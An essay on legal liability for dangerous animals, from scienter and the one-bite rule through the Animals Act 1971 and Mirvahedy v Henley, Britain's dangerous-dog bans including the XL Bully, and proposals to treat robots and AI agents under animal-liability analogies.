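In 1846, the year Parliament abolished deodands, the Court of Queen's Bench ruled in *May v Burdett* for a woman bitten by a monkey. She had not alleged that its keeper, Burdett, was careless. Without that allegation, a family suing a railway under the new Fatal Accidents Act would normally have lost. The court decided that Burdett had done wrong by keeping an animal he knew bit people, however well he secured it. A New York judgment of 1866 (*3 Keyes 263*) applied the same reasoning to a dog and held that anyone who keeps a known biter "keeps him at his peril".

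In *Phillips v. Garner* (1914), the Mississippi Supreme Court quoted the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, who divided harmful animals into two groups. If a lion, bear, wolf or monkey got loose and hurt someone, its owner had to pay even if it had never hurt anyone before. The owner of a bull or cow had to pay only if he knew that it did damage. Taking care was no defence for either group. Hale recalled a successful claim over a monkey that had broken its chain and bitten a child.

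The rules for wild species and for tame animals with a known vice both rested on the idea that the keeper had chosen to keep something dangerous. With a wild species, courts presumed that he knew about the danger and did not let him prove otherwise.

### Elephants and a camel

Courts chose which track applied based on the species, not the individual animal. In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), the Court of Appeal held the exhibitors of an elephant liable for its attack, whether or not they knew it was dangerous. Lord Justice Bowen explained that "people must not be wiser than the experience of mankind". If experience shows that a kind of animal is dangerous, anyone who keeps one takes the risk, even though some individuals can be tamed.

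*Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) applied strict liability for wild species to a very well-behaved elephant. Mr and Mrs Behrens appeared in a booth at a funfair beside the circus. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, six trained Burmese elephants walked past the booth several times a day. The couple's manager kept a small dog there, although the circus had banned dogs. The dog ran out, barking and snapping at one of the elephants. The elephant chased it, others followed, and they knocked down the booth. None of the elephants attacked anyone, but the falling booth seriously injured Mrs Behrens.

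ICLR's *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957) lists three possible defences for the circus among the issues before Mr Justice Devlin: that the elephant was tame, that someone else's forbidden dog had caused the trouble, and that the couple knew elephants passed their booth. He rejected all three. Devlin accepted that the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the law required him to treat her like a wild elephant loose in the funfair. Under the Roman rule, the dog's provocation would probably have excused the elephant's owner.

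The same approach could be just as hard on victims. A camel at a private zoo bit a visitor's hand, injuring him badly. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), the Court of Appeal sympathised with him but dismissed his claim. It accepted evidence that no wild camels existed anywhere, so it classed the camel as a domestic animal, and nobody had shown that the zoo's owner knew it might bite. The visitor also argued that the wire fence was too flimsy, but the court held that a keeper who did not know the camel might bite had no duty to build a better one. The evidence about wild camels was wrong, since a small population survives in the deserts of Mongolia and China.

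Sorting animals by species makes cases easier to decide and lets keepers know in advance which rule applies to them. But which species should carry strict liability depends on where people live. In 1900 a court in Upper Burma considered a claim by a man whose elephant had died after another elephant wounded it. The court declined to follow *Filburn* and required him to prove negligence. Elephants did so much ordinary work in Burma that the judges thought strict liability would be plainly unjust.

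### One free bite

For victims of tame animals, the difficulty was proving that the owner knew the animal was vicious. In *Mason v Keeling*, decided around 1700, the Court of King's Bench held that a man was not liable for harm done by his mongrel mastiff unless he knew it was vicious, even though he let it roam without a muzzle.

People often call this the "one free bite" rule. In *Laverty v Hogan* (1885), the New York City Court traced the phrase to a Scottish judge, Lord Cockburn, who said about attacks on sheep that every dog was entitled to "at least one worry". The New York judge allowed every dog one bite and every bull one gore.

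An owner could be liable for an animal's first attack if he already knew about the habit that led to it. In the English case of *Hudson v Roberts*, a bull that had never been known to gore anyone attacked a man wearing a red handkerchief. The owner had to pay because he knew the bull would run at anything red. The animal's motives did not matter. A Vermont court made a man pay for his ram's attack on a woman without deciding whether the ram was bad-tempered or only playing. The rabbis, by contrast, had cared a great deal about what an ox meant to do.

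An owner who kept a dog after its first bite was in a much worse legal position. The New York Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Leonard* cites an English ruling, *Smith v Pelah*, on a dog that "has once bit a man". The judge thought the owner should have hanged the dog. If the owner knew about that bite and still let the dog lie at his door, he was liable for the next one, even if the victim had trodden on the dog's toes.

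An owner who paid no attention to his animal was less likely to be held liable. The trial judge in *Laverty* had told the jury that it could treat an owner as having notice if he would have seen the danger by taking care. The appeal court held that this was wrong, because an owner had no duty to investigate a tame animal's character.

Companies had further protection, because an employee's knowledge that an animal was dangerous did not always count as the company's. The notes to *Laverty* report another New York case, in which a stable hand responsible for feeding and looking after a company's animals knew that one of its mules was vicious, but the court did not treat his knowledge as the company's. The same notes describe a case at Bolton, in England, in which a St Bernard knocked down a little boy, tore his cheek and shook him. The judge could not award damages without proof that the owner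 knew the dog was in the habit of biting people, and he called the law "barbarous".

### From animals to reservoirs

In the 1860s, judges extended the reasoning about dangerous animals to other things. A Lancashire mill owner named Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts underneath and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless and did not know about the shafts. In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn compared the water to straying cattle and biting animals. He held that anyone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril. The House of Lords upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

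The court in *Rylands* had drawn on the law of animals. By the time of *Filburn*, the borrowing had reversed, and Bowen explained liability for the elephant as an application of *Rylands*. The rule about things has lasted less well than the rule about animals. In the twentieth century, the House of Lords required that the thing had escaped from the defendant's land and that the type of damage was foreseeable. In 1994 Australia's highest court absorbed the whole rule into negligence. Judges found it hard to decide which uses of land were unusual enough for the rule to apply, but they seldom had trouble identifying a dangerous species.

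### The Animals Act 1971

Parliament replaced these rules in England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 6, a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. A camel's keeper can therefore no longer argue in defence that camels are domesticated in other countries.

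A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, or who heads a household in which a child under 16 does. If the animal escapes, its last keeper remains responsible until someone else becomes its keeper. The victims of an escaped bear therefore have someone to sue, unlike in Roman law.

| What happens | Must the keeper have known of the danger? |
|---|---|
| An animal of a dangerous species causes any damage (section 2(1)) | No |
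| Any other animal causes damage (section 2(2)) | Yes |
| A dog kills or injures livestock (section 3) | No |
| Livestock stray and damage land or property on it (section 4) | No |

In the House of Lords case *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls explained that under section 2(1) a tiger's keeper is liable even if he took every precaution, and even if he did not realise that tigers are dangerous.

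Section 2(2) covers dogs, horses, cattle and other animals that do not belong to a dangerous species. The victim must prove all of the following:

- (a) the animal was likely to cause damage of that kind unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe;
- (b) this was because of characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances";
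- (c) the keeper knew about those characteristics.

Condition (c) also covers what an employee in charge of the animal knew, so the stable hand's knowledge of the mule would probably count today. The text does not say it is enough that the keeper ought to have known.

The Law Commission, whose 1967 report led to the Act, justified treating known danger so strictly by comparing a savage Alsatian to a tiger. If anything, a stranger is more likely to be careful near the tiger. The Commission called such a dog a "wolf in sheep's clothing", a description the Court of Appeal quoted in *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021).

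A keeper has a defence if the damage was entirely the victim's fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, and a more limited defence against trespassers. When a family sues over a death, section 10 treats damage under these sections as the keeper's fault, so the family of someone killed by a tiger does not have to prove negligence.

### A frightened horse

Shortly after midnight in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the hotel he managed in Devon when a horse ran across the dual carriageway into his car, seriously injuring him. It was one of three that Andrew and Susan Henley kept in a field near their home. Something that was never identified had terrified the horses. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, then fled for about a mile before reaching the main road. The trial judge rejected the claim that the Henleys had fenced the field badly, so Mirvahedy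 could win only under section 2(2).

By the time the case reached the House of Lords, conditions (a) and (c) were not in dispute, and the question was whether bolting satisfied condition (b). Horses do not normally bolt, but bolting is normal when something frightens them badly enough. In *Breeden v Lampard* (1985), the Court of Appeal had thought it senseless to make a keeper pay for such behaviour, such as a kick from a horse that someone has approached too suddenly from behind. On that view, the words about particular circumstances only helped to define what was abnormal. The Lords disagreed, by three votes to two according to Mulheron's *Liability for Animals*. They held that dangerous behaviour can satisfy condition (b) even if every horse would behave the same way in those circumstances, so the Henleys had to pay.

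This means that condition (b) excludes very few cases. The High Court's decision in *Bodey v Hall* (2011) quotes Lord Nicholls's example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe, but only because cows are heavy, and they are heavy all the time, so the keeper would probably not be strictly liable.

The history of the Act counts against the majority's reading. The Law Commission's draft clause, which the Court of Appeal reproduces in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), did not contain condition (b). Parliament added it after critics said that the draft made keepers liable too often, and the majority's reading brings back much of the liability they had objected to. But the wording supports the majority, because Parliament could have left out the reference to particular times and circumstances if it had wanted to cover only abnormal animals.

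The decision also changed what a keeper has to know to be liable. Under the old rule, he had to know that the particular animal was vicious. Now he can be liable the first time an animal causes harm, because he knows how the species behaves when it is frightened, as most people who keep horses do. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a keeper was held liable when a "sensible" horse with no history of bad behaviour reared and fell on a trainee.

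In *Ford v Seymour-Williams*, the Court of Appeal held that a keeper is strictly liable for a horse's behaviour only if he knew of the particular circumstances that set it off. Lisa Ford, a groom, was riding a polo player's horse stabled at her employer's yard when it stopped, reared and fell on her. She sued her employer, who accepted that he was the horse's keeper. The horse died within minutes, and the trial judge found that it had reared because of a catastrophic internal injury, probably heart failure. Everyone involved knew that horses rear, but even the experts on horses had never known one rear for this reason, so the Court of Appeal dismissed her claim. Without this requirement, it reasoned, any keeper whose horse reared and hurt someone would be liable, and horses would be in almost the same position as tigers.

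That result is hard to reconcile with *Mirvahedy*. The Henleys did not know what had frightened their horses, yet fear was a specific enough circumstance to make them liable. In *Ford*, the court refused to treat pain or panic as the circumstance because these were only reactions to the internal injury. If it had described Tommy's behaviour as broadly as the Lords described that of the Henleys' horses, Ford might have had a better chance. Her lawyer pointed out that, on the court's approach, discovering more about the cause can make it harder for a victim to win. The court answered that each case depends on its own evidence, which does not really remove the difficulty.

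In a riding case reported in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025), the judge noted that judges and academics had repeatedly criticised section 2(2) over fifty years. The government consulted on changes in 2009, and reformers have proposed two bills, but Mulheron notes that Parliament did not change the law. Some lawyers now suggest applying the section to AI agents, so its obscurities may matter in AI cases too.

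### The same horse in America and Germany

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, which summarizes American law on civil wrongs, still treats wild animals differently from other animals. Under section 22, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. Section 23 imposes the same liability for any other animal if the owner knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from those tendencies. The "reason to know" standard makes it harder for owners to avoid liability by ignoring warning signs. But because the tendency must be abnormal, the Henleys would not have been strictly liable under section 23 for a horse that bolted as any frightened horse might.

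Roughly three dozen states have passed statutes that make owners liable for a dog's first bite. Counts vary because some of these laws cover only certain losses. California's statute applies regardless of the dog's past behavior or what its owner knew, while Texas still relies on the one-bite rule. These statutes generally cover only dogs, so someone injured by a bull usually has to rely on the common law.

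The known-vice rule can be harsh, as it was in New York. *Bard v. Jahnke* (reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center) concerns a dairy bull that roamed a barn unrestrained and injured a man named Bard. None of the farmer's bulls had ever hurt anyone. In 2006 the state's highest court held that the farmer was not strictly liable, because he did not know of any vice, and that Bard could not sue him for negligence either. The court ended its ban on negligence claims in 2025, in *Flanders v. Goodfellow*.

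German law distinguishes animals by what people use them for. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, anyone who keeps an animal is strictly liable if it kills or injures a person or damages property. Since 1908, however, the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his profession, business or livelihood has been able to escape liability by proving that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened even with such care. If the Henleys kept their horses for pleasure, they would be liable in Germany as in England. A farmer whose plough horse broke through the same fences could probably avoid liability, because the court had found nothing wrong with the fencing.

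### What keepers do under each rule

Economists compare such rules by how each affects a keeper's behavior. Suppose an animal has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, which averages $100,000 a year. A stronger enclosure, costing $30,000 a year, would reduce the chance to 0.4% and the average harm to $40,000. The enclosure is worth having because it prevents an average of $60,000 of harm a year, twice its cost.

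| Average yearly cost | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge rule, if the keeper is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the keeper, without the enclosure | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| To the keeper, with the enclosure | $70,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| What a self-interested keeper does | Builds it | Builds it | Does not build it |
| To victims, after that choice | $0 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

Under strict liability, the keeper pays for all the harm, so he builds the enclosure to reduce his total cost from $100,000 to $70,000. Under negligence, he also builds it, because a careful keeper does not have to pay for accidents, and victims bear the remaining $40,000. The negligence result assumes that a court would recognise the enclosure as a reasonable precaution. If the court has never heard of it, a keeper can go without it and still look careful. Under strict liability, he saves money by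 building it whether or not the court knows about it.

Under the knowledge rule, a keeper who doesn't know his animal is dangerous pays nothing for the harm it does, so he has no financial reason to contain it. Once he knows of the danger, his costs are the same as under strict liability.

Now suppose that only one in ten of these animals is dangerous, the rest are harmless, and a $500 test can tell them apart. Under strict liability, a keeper who does nothing expects to pay $10,000 a year on average. If he tests the animal and builds the enclosure only when necessary, he expects to pay $7,500, which is $500 for the test plus a one-in-ten chance of paying $70,000, so he buys the test. Under the knowledge rule, the same test would raise his expected cost from nothing to $7,500. He would refuse even a free test, because learning that the animal was dangerous could only cost him money.

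The rule in *Laverty* allowed this sort of ignorance, since owners had no duty to find out. Not every keeper would take advantage of it, because someone who lives with a dog has his own reasons to learn whether it bites. A business whose animals endanger mainly strangers has more incentive to stay ignorant, particularly if it can avoid liability by keeping a stable hand's warnings from its managers.

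Negligence is better in this respect if courts treat testing as part of reasonable care, but they may not. In *McQuaker*, the zoo owner's lack of knowledge defeated the negligence claim as well.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, describes another difference between the two rules. The amount of harm depends on how many animals people keep as well as on how carefully they keep them. Suppose the animal in the example is worth $50,000 a year to its keeper. Under negligence, he builds the enclosure for $30,000 and gains $20,000, while victims lose $40,000. Giving up the animal would leave people $20,000 better off overall. Strict liability gives him a reason to do so, because he must pay for both the enclosure and the harm, a total of $70,000. The cost of the enclosure discourages some keepers under negligence too, but only strict liability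 makes all of them take account of the harm that remains after reasonable precautions.

A court could in theory use negligence to do the same by ruling that a reasonable person would not have kept the animal at all, but in practice courts ask how the defendant behaved on the day of the accident. They are also poorly placed to judge how much an owner enjoys having a third horse.

### The case against strict liability

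In the example, strict liability does not make the keeper any more careful than negligence does. He builds the same enclosure and pays another $40,000 a year for accidents he could not reasonably have prevented. The Henleys were in this position, since nobody proved anything wrong with their fences. Lord Nicholls gave the argument for such keepers, that people who live in a country full of horses and cattle may have to accept the ordinary risks as part of "the normal give and take of life". He also gave the opposing argument, that someone who chooses to keep an animal he knows to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the loss, and he left the choice to Parliament.

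Strict liability can also discourage activities that are worth having. Suppose the animal worth $50,000 to its keeper also provides $40,000 of benefits to neighbours who do not pay for them. The total benefit of $90,000 is more than the $70,000 cost of keeping it safely, but under strict liability the keeper would still give it up. Germany's exception for working animals and the elephant ruling in Burma both protect keepers of useful animals, though neither requires proof that anyone else benefits. A farmer already earns money from his cows, so their usefulness alone does not explain why an injured passer-by should bear the loss.

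The horse industry objected to *Mirvahedy*. Horse & Hound's *Lords rule on owner liability* quoted the insurance broker Barry Fehler, who called it "a very bad day for the horse world", and warned that insurers might stop offering liability cover. Horse & Hound's *MP calls for strict liability to be lifted* later reported that the government was seeking views on changes to the Act that might ease the burden of premiums. That burden may have been real for riding schools with small profits. But Parliament did not change the Act, and strict liability has evidently not stopped people in England from keeping horses.

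The objection is strongest when the victim chose to take part. Many cases after *Mirvahedy* involved riders and grooms, who knew about horses and gained something from being near them. Shavell's analysis supports treating them differently, because a victim who expects full compensation has less reason to limit his exposure to danger. The Act partly does this through the defence of accepted risk. In *Bodey v Hall*, the judge found that an experienced horsewoman thrown from a pony trap had fully understood that it might tip over. The defence does not cover employees who run the ordinary risks of their jobs, and it would not have applied to Mirvahedy, who was driving home.

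None of these rules works well if the keeper cannot pay. A keeper with only $500,000 can lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of a $10 million accident costs him $5,000 a year on average. He will not spend $30,000 to reduce that risk under either strict liability or negligence. Since the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, private keepers of listed species in Great Britain have needed a licence and insurance against the harm their animals may do.

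## Dangerous dogs since 1991: destruction orders and breed bans

After a keeper has paid compensation, the animal that did the harm is usually still alive. In Britain, criminal courts decide whether to destroy a dog that has attacked someone and whether to imprison its owner, mainly under the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*. The Act also bans some types of dog, however well an individual dog behaves.

### Two months from attack to Act

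In 1989 two Rottweilers killed an eleven-year-old girl, Kelly Lynch, at Dunoon in Scotland, but the government did not ban the breed. In May 1991 pit bull terriers mauled a man, Frank Tempest, in Lincoln and a six-year-old girl, Rucksana Khan, in Bradford. Newspapers described their injuries in detail and demanded action. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025), published by A-LAW, an association of animal-welfare lawyers, calls the Act a rushed response to fatal attacks, but Tempest and Khan both survived.

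Within days the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised a ban. His aim was "to rid the country of the menace of these fighting dogs", and he took the bill through the Commons in one day, according to A-LAW's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2024). The bill became law in July.

Section 1 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 named the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and let the Home Secretary add any type that appeared to him to be bred for fighting. He soon added the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. Some writers would copy this power for dangerous robots. Nobody may breed, sell, give away or abandon a dog of these types, or take it out in public without a muzzle and lead. People who already had one could keep it if they registered it and had it neutered.

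Dogs of different breeds interbreed, so the Act refers to a "type", which the courts have held to be wider than a breed. An expert compares the dog with a breeders' description and asks whether it has a substantial number of the listed features, so a dog can legally be a pit bull whatever its parents were. If the prosecution alleges that a dog is of a banned type, the court presumes that it is unless the owner proves otherwise. The High Court early on described the drafting as "a piece of Delphic legislation", in a passage quoted by A-LAW.

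### The owner in the dock

Section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 covers dogs of every breed. The owner, or whoever is in charge of the dog at the time, commits a crime if it is dangerously out of control, meaning that people have good reason to fear it will injure someone, whether or not it does. In 1991 the maximum sentence was two years. In 2014 Parliament extended the offence to private homes, with an exception for dogs that attack intruders, and raised the maximum to fourteen years if the victim dies.

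In *R v Bezzina*, the Court of Appeal held that this crime does not require a guilty mind, so an owner could be guilty without knowing that his dog might attack. The court later set a limit in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013). Police had broken down a man's door to search his home, and his pit bull ran out and bit several officers. The court quashed his conviction under section 3 because an owner must have done or failed to do something that helped cause the danger.

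Owners of dogs that kill can now receive long prison sentences, whereas the owner of the sow at Savigny lost only his pigs. In February 2024 two XL Bullies, a large and muscular type of dog, killed Esther Martin at her son-in-law's home in Essex. *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny* (Webb, 2026) reports that a court jailed him for ten years for owning one of the dogs and banned him from keeping dogs for life. Prosecutors can also charge owners with manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. They did so in August 2026 after a German Shepherd killed a man during a dispute over a footpath in Wakefield, according to *UK Dog Owner Charged With Manslaughter After German Shepherd Mauls Man* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

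### Whether the dog dies

Until 1997, courts that convicted the owner of a banned dog, or of a dog that had injured someone while out of control, had to order the dog's destruction. In 1992 magistrates in London ordered the destruction of a pit bull called Dempsey, who had hurt nobody, because someone had taken off her muzzle in public when she was about to be sick. Her owner fought the order for three years and won on a point of procedure.

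Parliament then amended the Act. Courts must still order destruction in such cases unless they are satisfied that the dog would not be a danger to public safety, according to the Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order*. They must consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether its owner is a fit and proper person to be in charge of it. Under the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Flack*, judges should consider suspending the order if conditions such as a muzzle would make the dog safe, according to *Dangerous Dogs*, by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen. The owner of a spared dog of a banned type has two months to get a certificate of exemption. If there is no prosecution, a magistrate can order destruction under the same test.

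The law on dangerous dogs is mainly preventive. The court considers what the dog is likely to do next and, unlike the rabbis judging an ox, doesn't have to consider what the animal intended. In principle, a judge can spare a dog that has killed if the judge believes it is now safe, and can order the destruction of a banned dog that has never bitten anyone because its owner is unfit, which would make no sense as a punishment for the dog.

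The Sentencing Council's *Contingent Destruction Order* lists the degree of harm first among the reasons a court might give for sparing a dog. This could reflect a wish for retribution rather than prevention, although a severe injury is also evidence of what the dog might do again. The rule before 1997 is harder to defend as prevention, because courts had to order dogs like Dempsey destroyed whether or not they were dangerous.

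### A hearing in California

California decides what happens to a dog separately from whether its owner is guilty. Under the state's Food and Agricultural Code, an animal control officer who has investigated a dog and has good reason to think it vicious can petition for a hearing. The owner receives a copy of the petition and notice of the hearing, which must take place five to ten working days later. The court can accept incident reports and written witness statements, and it decides on the balance of probabilities. A dog that severely injured or killed someone without provocation counts as vicious. The court may not label a dog vicious for injuring a person who was tormenting it or trespassing.

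The owner has five days to appeal, and a different judge then rehears the case from the beginning. Animal control may destroy the dog only after a finding that its release would create a significant threat to the public. Otherwise, the court sets conditions for keeping the dog. The court can also bar the owner from having any dog for up to three years. Cities and counties may use their own procedures, but state law forbids them to declare dogs dangerous by breed.

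California differs most from Britain in the burden of proof. Californian officials have to show that the dog is too dangerous to release. In Britain, an owner whose dog has injured someone has to persuade the court that it is safe, so a dog that would be released in California for lack of evidence is destroyed.

### The XL Bully

The same sequence began again thirty years after the first ban. The academic book *Banning the XL Bully* starts its account with Jack Lis, a ten-year-old killed by an XL Bully in Caerphilly in November 2021. Several more deaths followed. On 14 September 2023 two dogs fatally injured a man in Staffordshire, and the next day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that XL Bullies would join the banned list.

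From February 2024 it was a crime in England and Wales to own an XL Bully without a certificate of exemption. Defra, the environment department, had estimated that there were 10,000 XL Bullies. The UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026) reports that more than 57,000 owners registered one and only 406 claimed compensation for having their dog put down. The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises ministers on animal welfare, concluded that ministers could not have fully understood the effects of the ban because the data were so poor.

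The BBC's *100 dogs a month destroyed since XL bully ban* reported that police were destroying more than a hundred dangerous dogs a month and that the cost of kennelling seized dogs had risen sixfold to £25 million a year.

The government has since adjusted the rules for exempted dogs. Since 1 November 2026, an adult must supervise any child under 12 who is in close contact with an exempted dog at home (LADbible, *Full list of dog breeds affected by new laws*, 2026). But since July 2026 owners of exempted XL Bullies have not needed third-party insurance, which private keepers of tigers still need. The veterinary charity PDSA welcomed the change, but it may mean that nobody is able to compensate a stranger mauled by an exempted XL Bully.

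### Before and after

Critics of breed bans usually begin with hospital admissions, which rose in England from 4.76 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 18.7 in 2023, according to the University of Liverpool's *Mental trauma succeeds 1 in 7 dog related injuries, claims data suggest*. Admissions rose by 77% between 2010–11 and 2024–25, while the number of dogs rose by about 35% between 2011 and 2025, according to a report by the government's taskforce on responsible dog ownership, summarised in Tierwelt's *Hundebisse* (2026). The 1991 Act clearly did not stop the rise, but it may have reduced attacks by the dogs it banned. James McNally told a House of Commons committee that bites and deaths from the banned types had fallen even as total deaths rose from about three a year to ten.

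The figures on either side of the XL Bully ban show little change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, England | Almost 11,000 (2023–24) | 10,787 (2024–25) |
| Recorded dog-attack offences | 31,398 (2023) | 32,568 (2024) |
| Deaths involving XL Bullies | 5 (2023) | At least 6 (first 12 months of the ban) |

The figures for admissions come from the BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* and the taskforce, and those for offences come from Countryfile's *Two years on*. The Independent's *UK dog attack injuries continue to rise despite XL bully ban* (2026) gives 29,400 attacks that caused injury in 2025, compared with 16,040 in 2020. The 2025 figure looks like a fall from 2024, but the counts for those two years may not cover the same police forces or offences.

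Deaths are even harder to compare. According to a talk reported in Vet Times (2024), official figures showed 15 deaths in 2023 and 8 so far in 2024, but these depended on when inquests finished and officials issued death certificates. Counted by the date of the attack, the two years were much the same.

Such small numbers also vary a lot by chance. If XL Bullies kill five people a year on average, chance alone will produce two or fewer deaths in about one year in eight, and six or more in nearly four years in ten. One year of figures therefore cannot show whether the ban has worked. A sudden fall was also unlikely, because more than 57,000 of the dogs were still alive and legally owned. A senior police officer told the BBC, in *'I dread the phone ringing'*, that attacks would probably get worse before they got better, as dogs bought before the ban reached maturity.

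### Denmark and Missouri

In 2010 Denmark banned thirteen breeds. It ordered owners to put down all pit bulls and tosas, and to muzzle and leash existing dogs of the other breeds in public. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) counted bites treated at the emergency department in Odense from 2002 to 2015. The average fell 15%, from 103 to 87 every six months, but nearly all of the drop was in bites in private places, where the muzzle rule did not apply.

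The researchers then used the figures from before the ban to predict what would have happened without it. Bites in private places were 8% lower than predicted and bites in public 22% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. These estimates are too uncertain to support the view that breed bans do not work, although Nilson and colleagues take them as support for it. The result for public places is compatible with anything from a 36% fall to a doubling. The researchers also note that the hospital did not record breeds. If the banned dogs had caused one bite in twenty, removing them all would have cut the total by 5%, which a study of this size could not have detected.

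Comparing places avoids some of these problems. Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, matched towns that restricted breeds with similar towns that did not, and found no association between the restrictions and the rate of emergency visits. Both researchers worked for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which opposes breed bans, but the design is sound. Other studies have found an effect. Nilson and colleagues cite one from Catalonia, where hospital admissions for dog bites declined between 1997 and 2008, which the researchers thought might be due to regulation.

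Together, these studies make it unlikely that breed bans greatly reduce the total number of bites. They cannot show whether bans prevent deaths, because almost none of the bites they count are fatal.

### The argument over breed

Defenders of the XL Bully ban point to the severity of the dogs' attacks. Skeptic's *American Bully XL Attacks and the Campaign That Banned the Breed* attributes five of ten British deaths from dog attacks in 2022, and five of nine in 2023, to these dogs. If the 57,000 registered dogs were all there were, they made up about one British dog in two hundred, and an XL Bully was roughly two hundred times as likely as another dog to kill somebody. Even if only a third of XL Bullies were registered, the ratio would still be about seventy. Some of the breed identifications came from press reports and may be wrong, but only a great many mistakes could remove a difference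 that large.

The usual reply is that owners matter more than breed. Nottingham Trent University's *Study suggests responsible ownership is key to preventing dog attacks* (2022) describes research for Defra which found that training and socialising dogs could prevent many attacks. In *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*, Mansfield (2026) reports that Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, argues that the law should concentrate on irresponsible owners. There is also some evidence against the claim about severity. Creedon and Ó'Súilleabháin (2017), in *Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation*, surveyed 140 bites in Ireland and found no significant difference between restricted and unrestricted breeds in the medical treatment victims needed. But the survey relied on volunteers, and we can learn almost nothing about deaths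 from 140 bites.

Both sides could be right about the XL Bully. A very strong dog does more damage when it attacks, and people who want an intimidating dog may also train it badly. The effect of a ban depends on what those people buy next. The XL Bully descends partly from the pit bull, and breeders could sell it legally while only the pit bull was on the list. The ban could save several lives a year if buyers now choose smaller dogs, but it will save fewer than the death figures suggest if they move to another powerful type. Researchers could find out which happens by recording the type of dog, the injury and the owner's history after every serious attack. The Animal Sentience Committee supports an inquiry into each one, rather like an inquest. The taskforce, whose remit did not include breed bans, wants a legal duty to record incidents.

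### What follows a shocking attack

In 1991 and again in 2023, ministers announced a ban within days of a widely reported attack. In both cases the victims had suffered horrifying injuries, and the press could blame one recognisable kind of dog. When ministers announced the 2023 ban, their estimate of the number of dogs was less than a fifth of the true figure. The record firmly supports the claim that British governments have announced bans before they had good evidence.

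This history is weaker support for a prediction, because two bans are a small sample and it is easy to forget attacks that led to no ban, such as the one that killed Kelly Lynch. Rottweilers were popular family dogs in 1989, while few voters owned a pit bull in 1991, which may be why ministers banned pit bulls but not Rottweilers.

Parliament has never removed a type of dog from Britain's banned list, but it has given courts more freedom to spare individual dogs and increased the penalties for owners. By contrast, the Netherlands dropped its pit bull ban after about fifteen years because bites had not fallen, and Wyker and Gupta report that at least a dozen Missouri towns have repealed their breed laws since 2018.

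## Proposals to treat robots and AI like animals, and the objections

In 2009 Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed that the law should treat robots like domesticated animals, in what seems to be the first full statement of the idea. The philosopher John Danaher's blog post *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) quotes their proposal that a robot's owner should be "held liable for the negligent supervision of that machine". The usual argument is that even the best horse trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, and even the best programmer cannot fully predict a robot that acts partly by itself, but neither fact excuses the person in charge. The proposed rule was milder than the common law on animals known to bite, because only careless owners would be liable.

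A year later, Kelley and colleagues revised the framework to distinguish mainly between dangerous and safe robots. They suggested banning or restricting the dangerous ones, as the law does with dangerous dogs. Robots would be even harder to classify than dogs, because the same mechanical arm may be harmless when it sorts parcels and dangerous when it lifts a patient, and new software can quickly change what it does.

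### Does it matter that people design robots?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio objected in 2018 that animals are a poor model for robots because humans create robots entirely. They argued that engineers understand a robot's circuits completely and programmers write its instructions. Even a robot that learns depends on people to set it up and train it, whereas an animal's owner can only train it. They still wanted manufacturers to be liable, but on the grounds that robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability" rather than by analogy with animals.

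Danaher replies that this contrast is overdrawn. Domesticated animals are partly artificial too, because people have bred them for many generations. The teams that build robots rely on hardware and software that others made, and some of that software is opaque to everyone. Knowing how a creature works also doesn't make anyone responsible for it. Scientists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, for example, without becoming responsible for what it does.

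Danaher also questions whether people lack control over animals. The neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio transmitter to stop the animal mid-charge. The law could require all farmers to implant such electrodes in their animals, but most people would consider that cruel. Danaher concludes that the control we demand from keepers depends partly on whether the thing they keep can be wronged.

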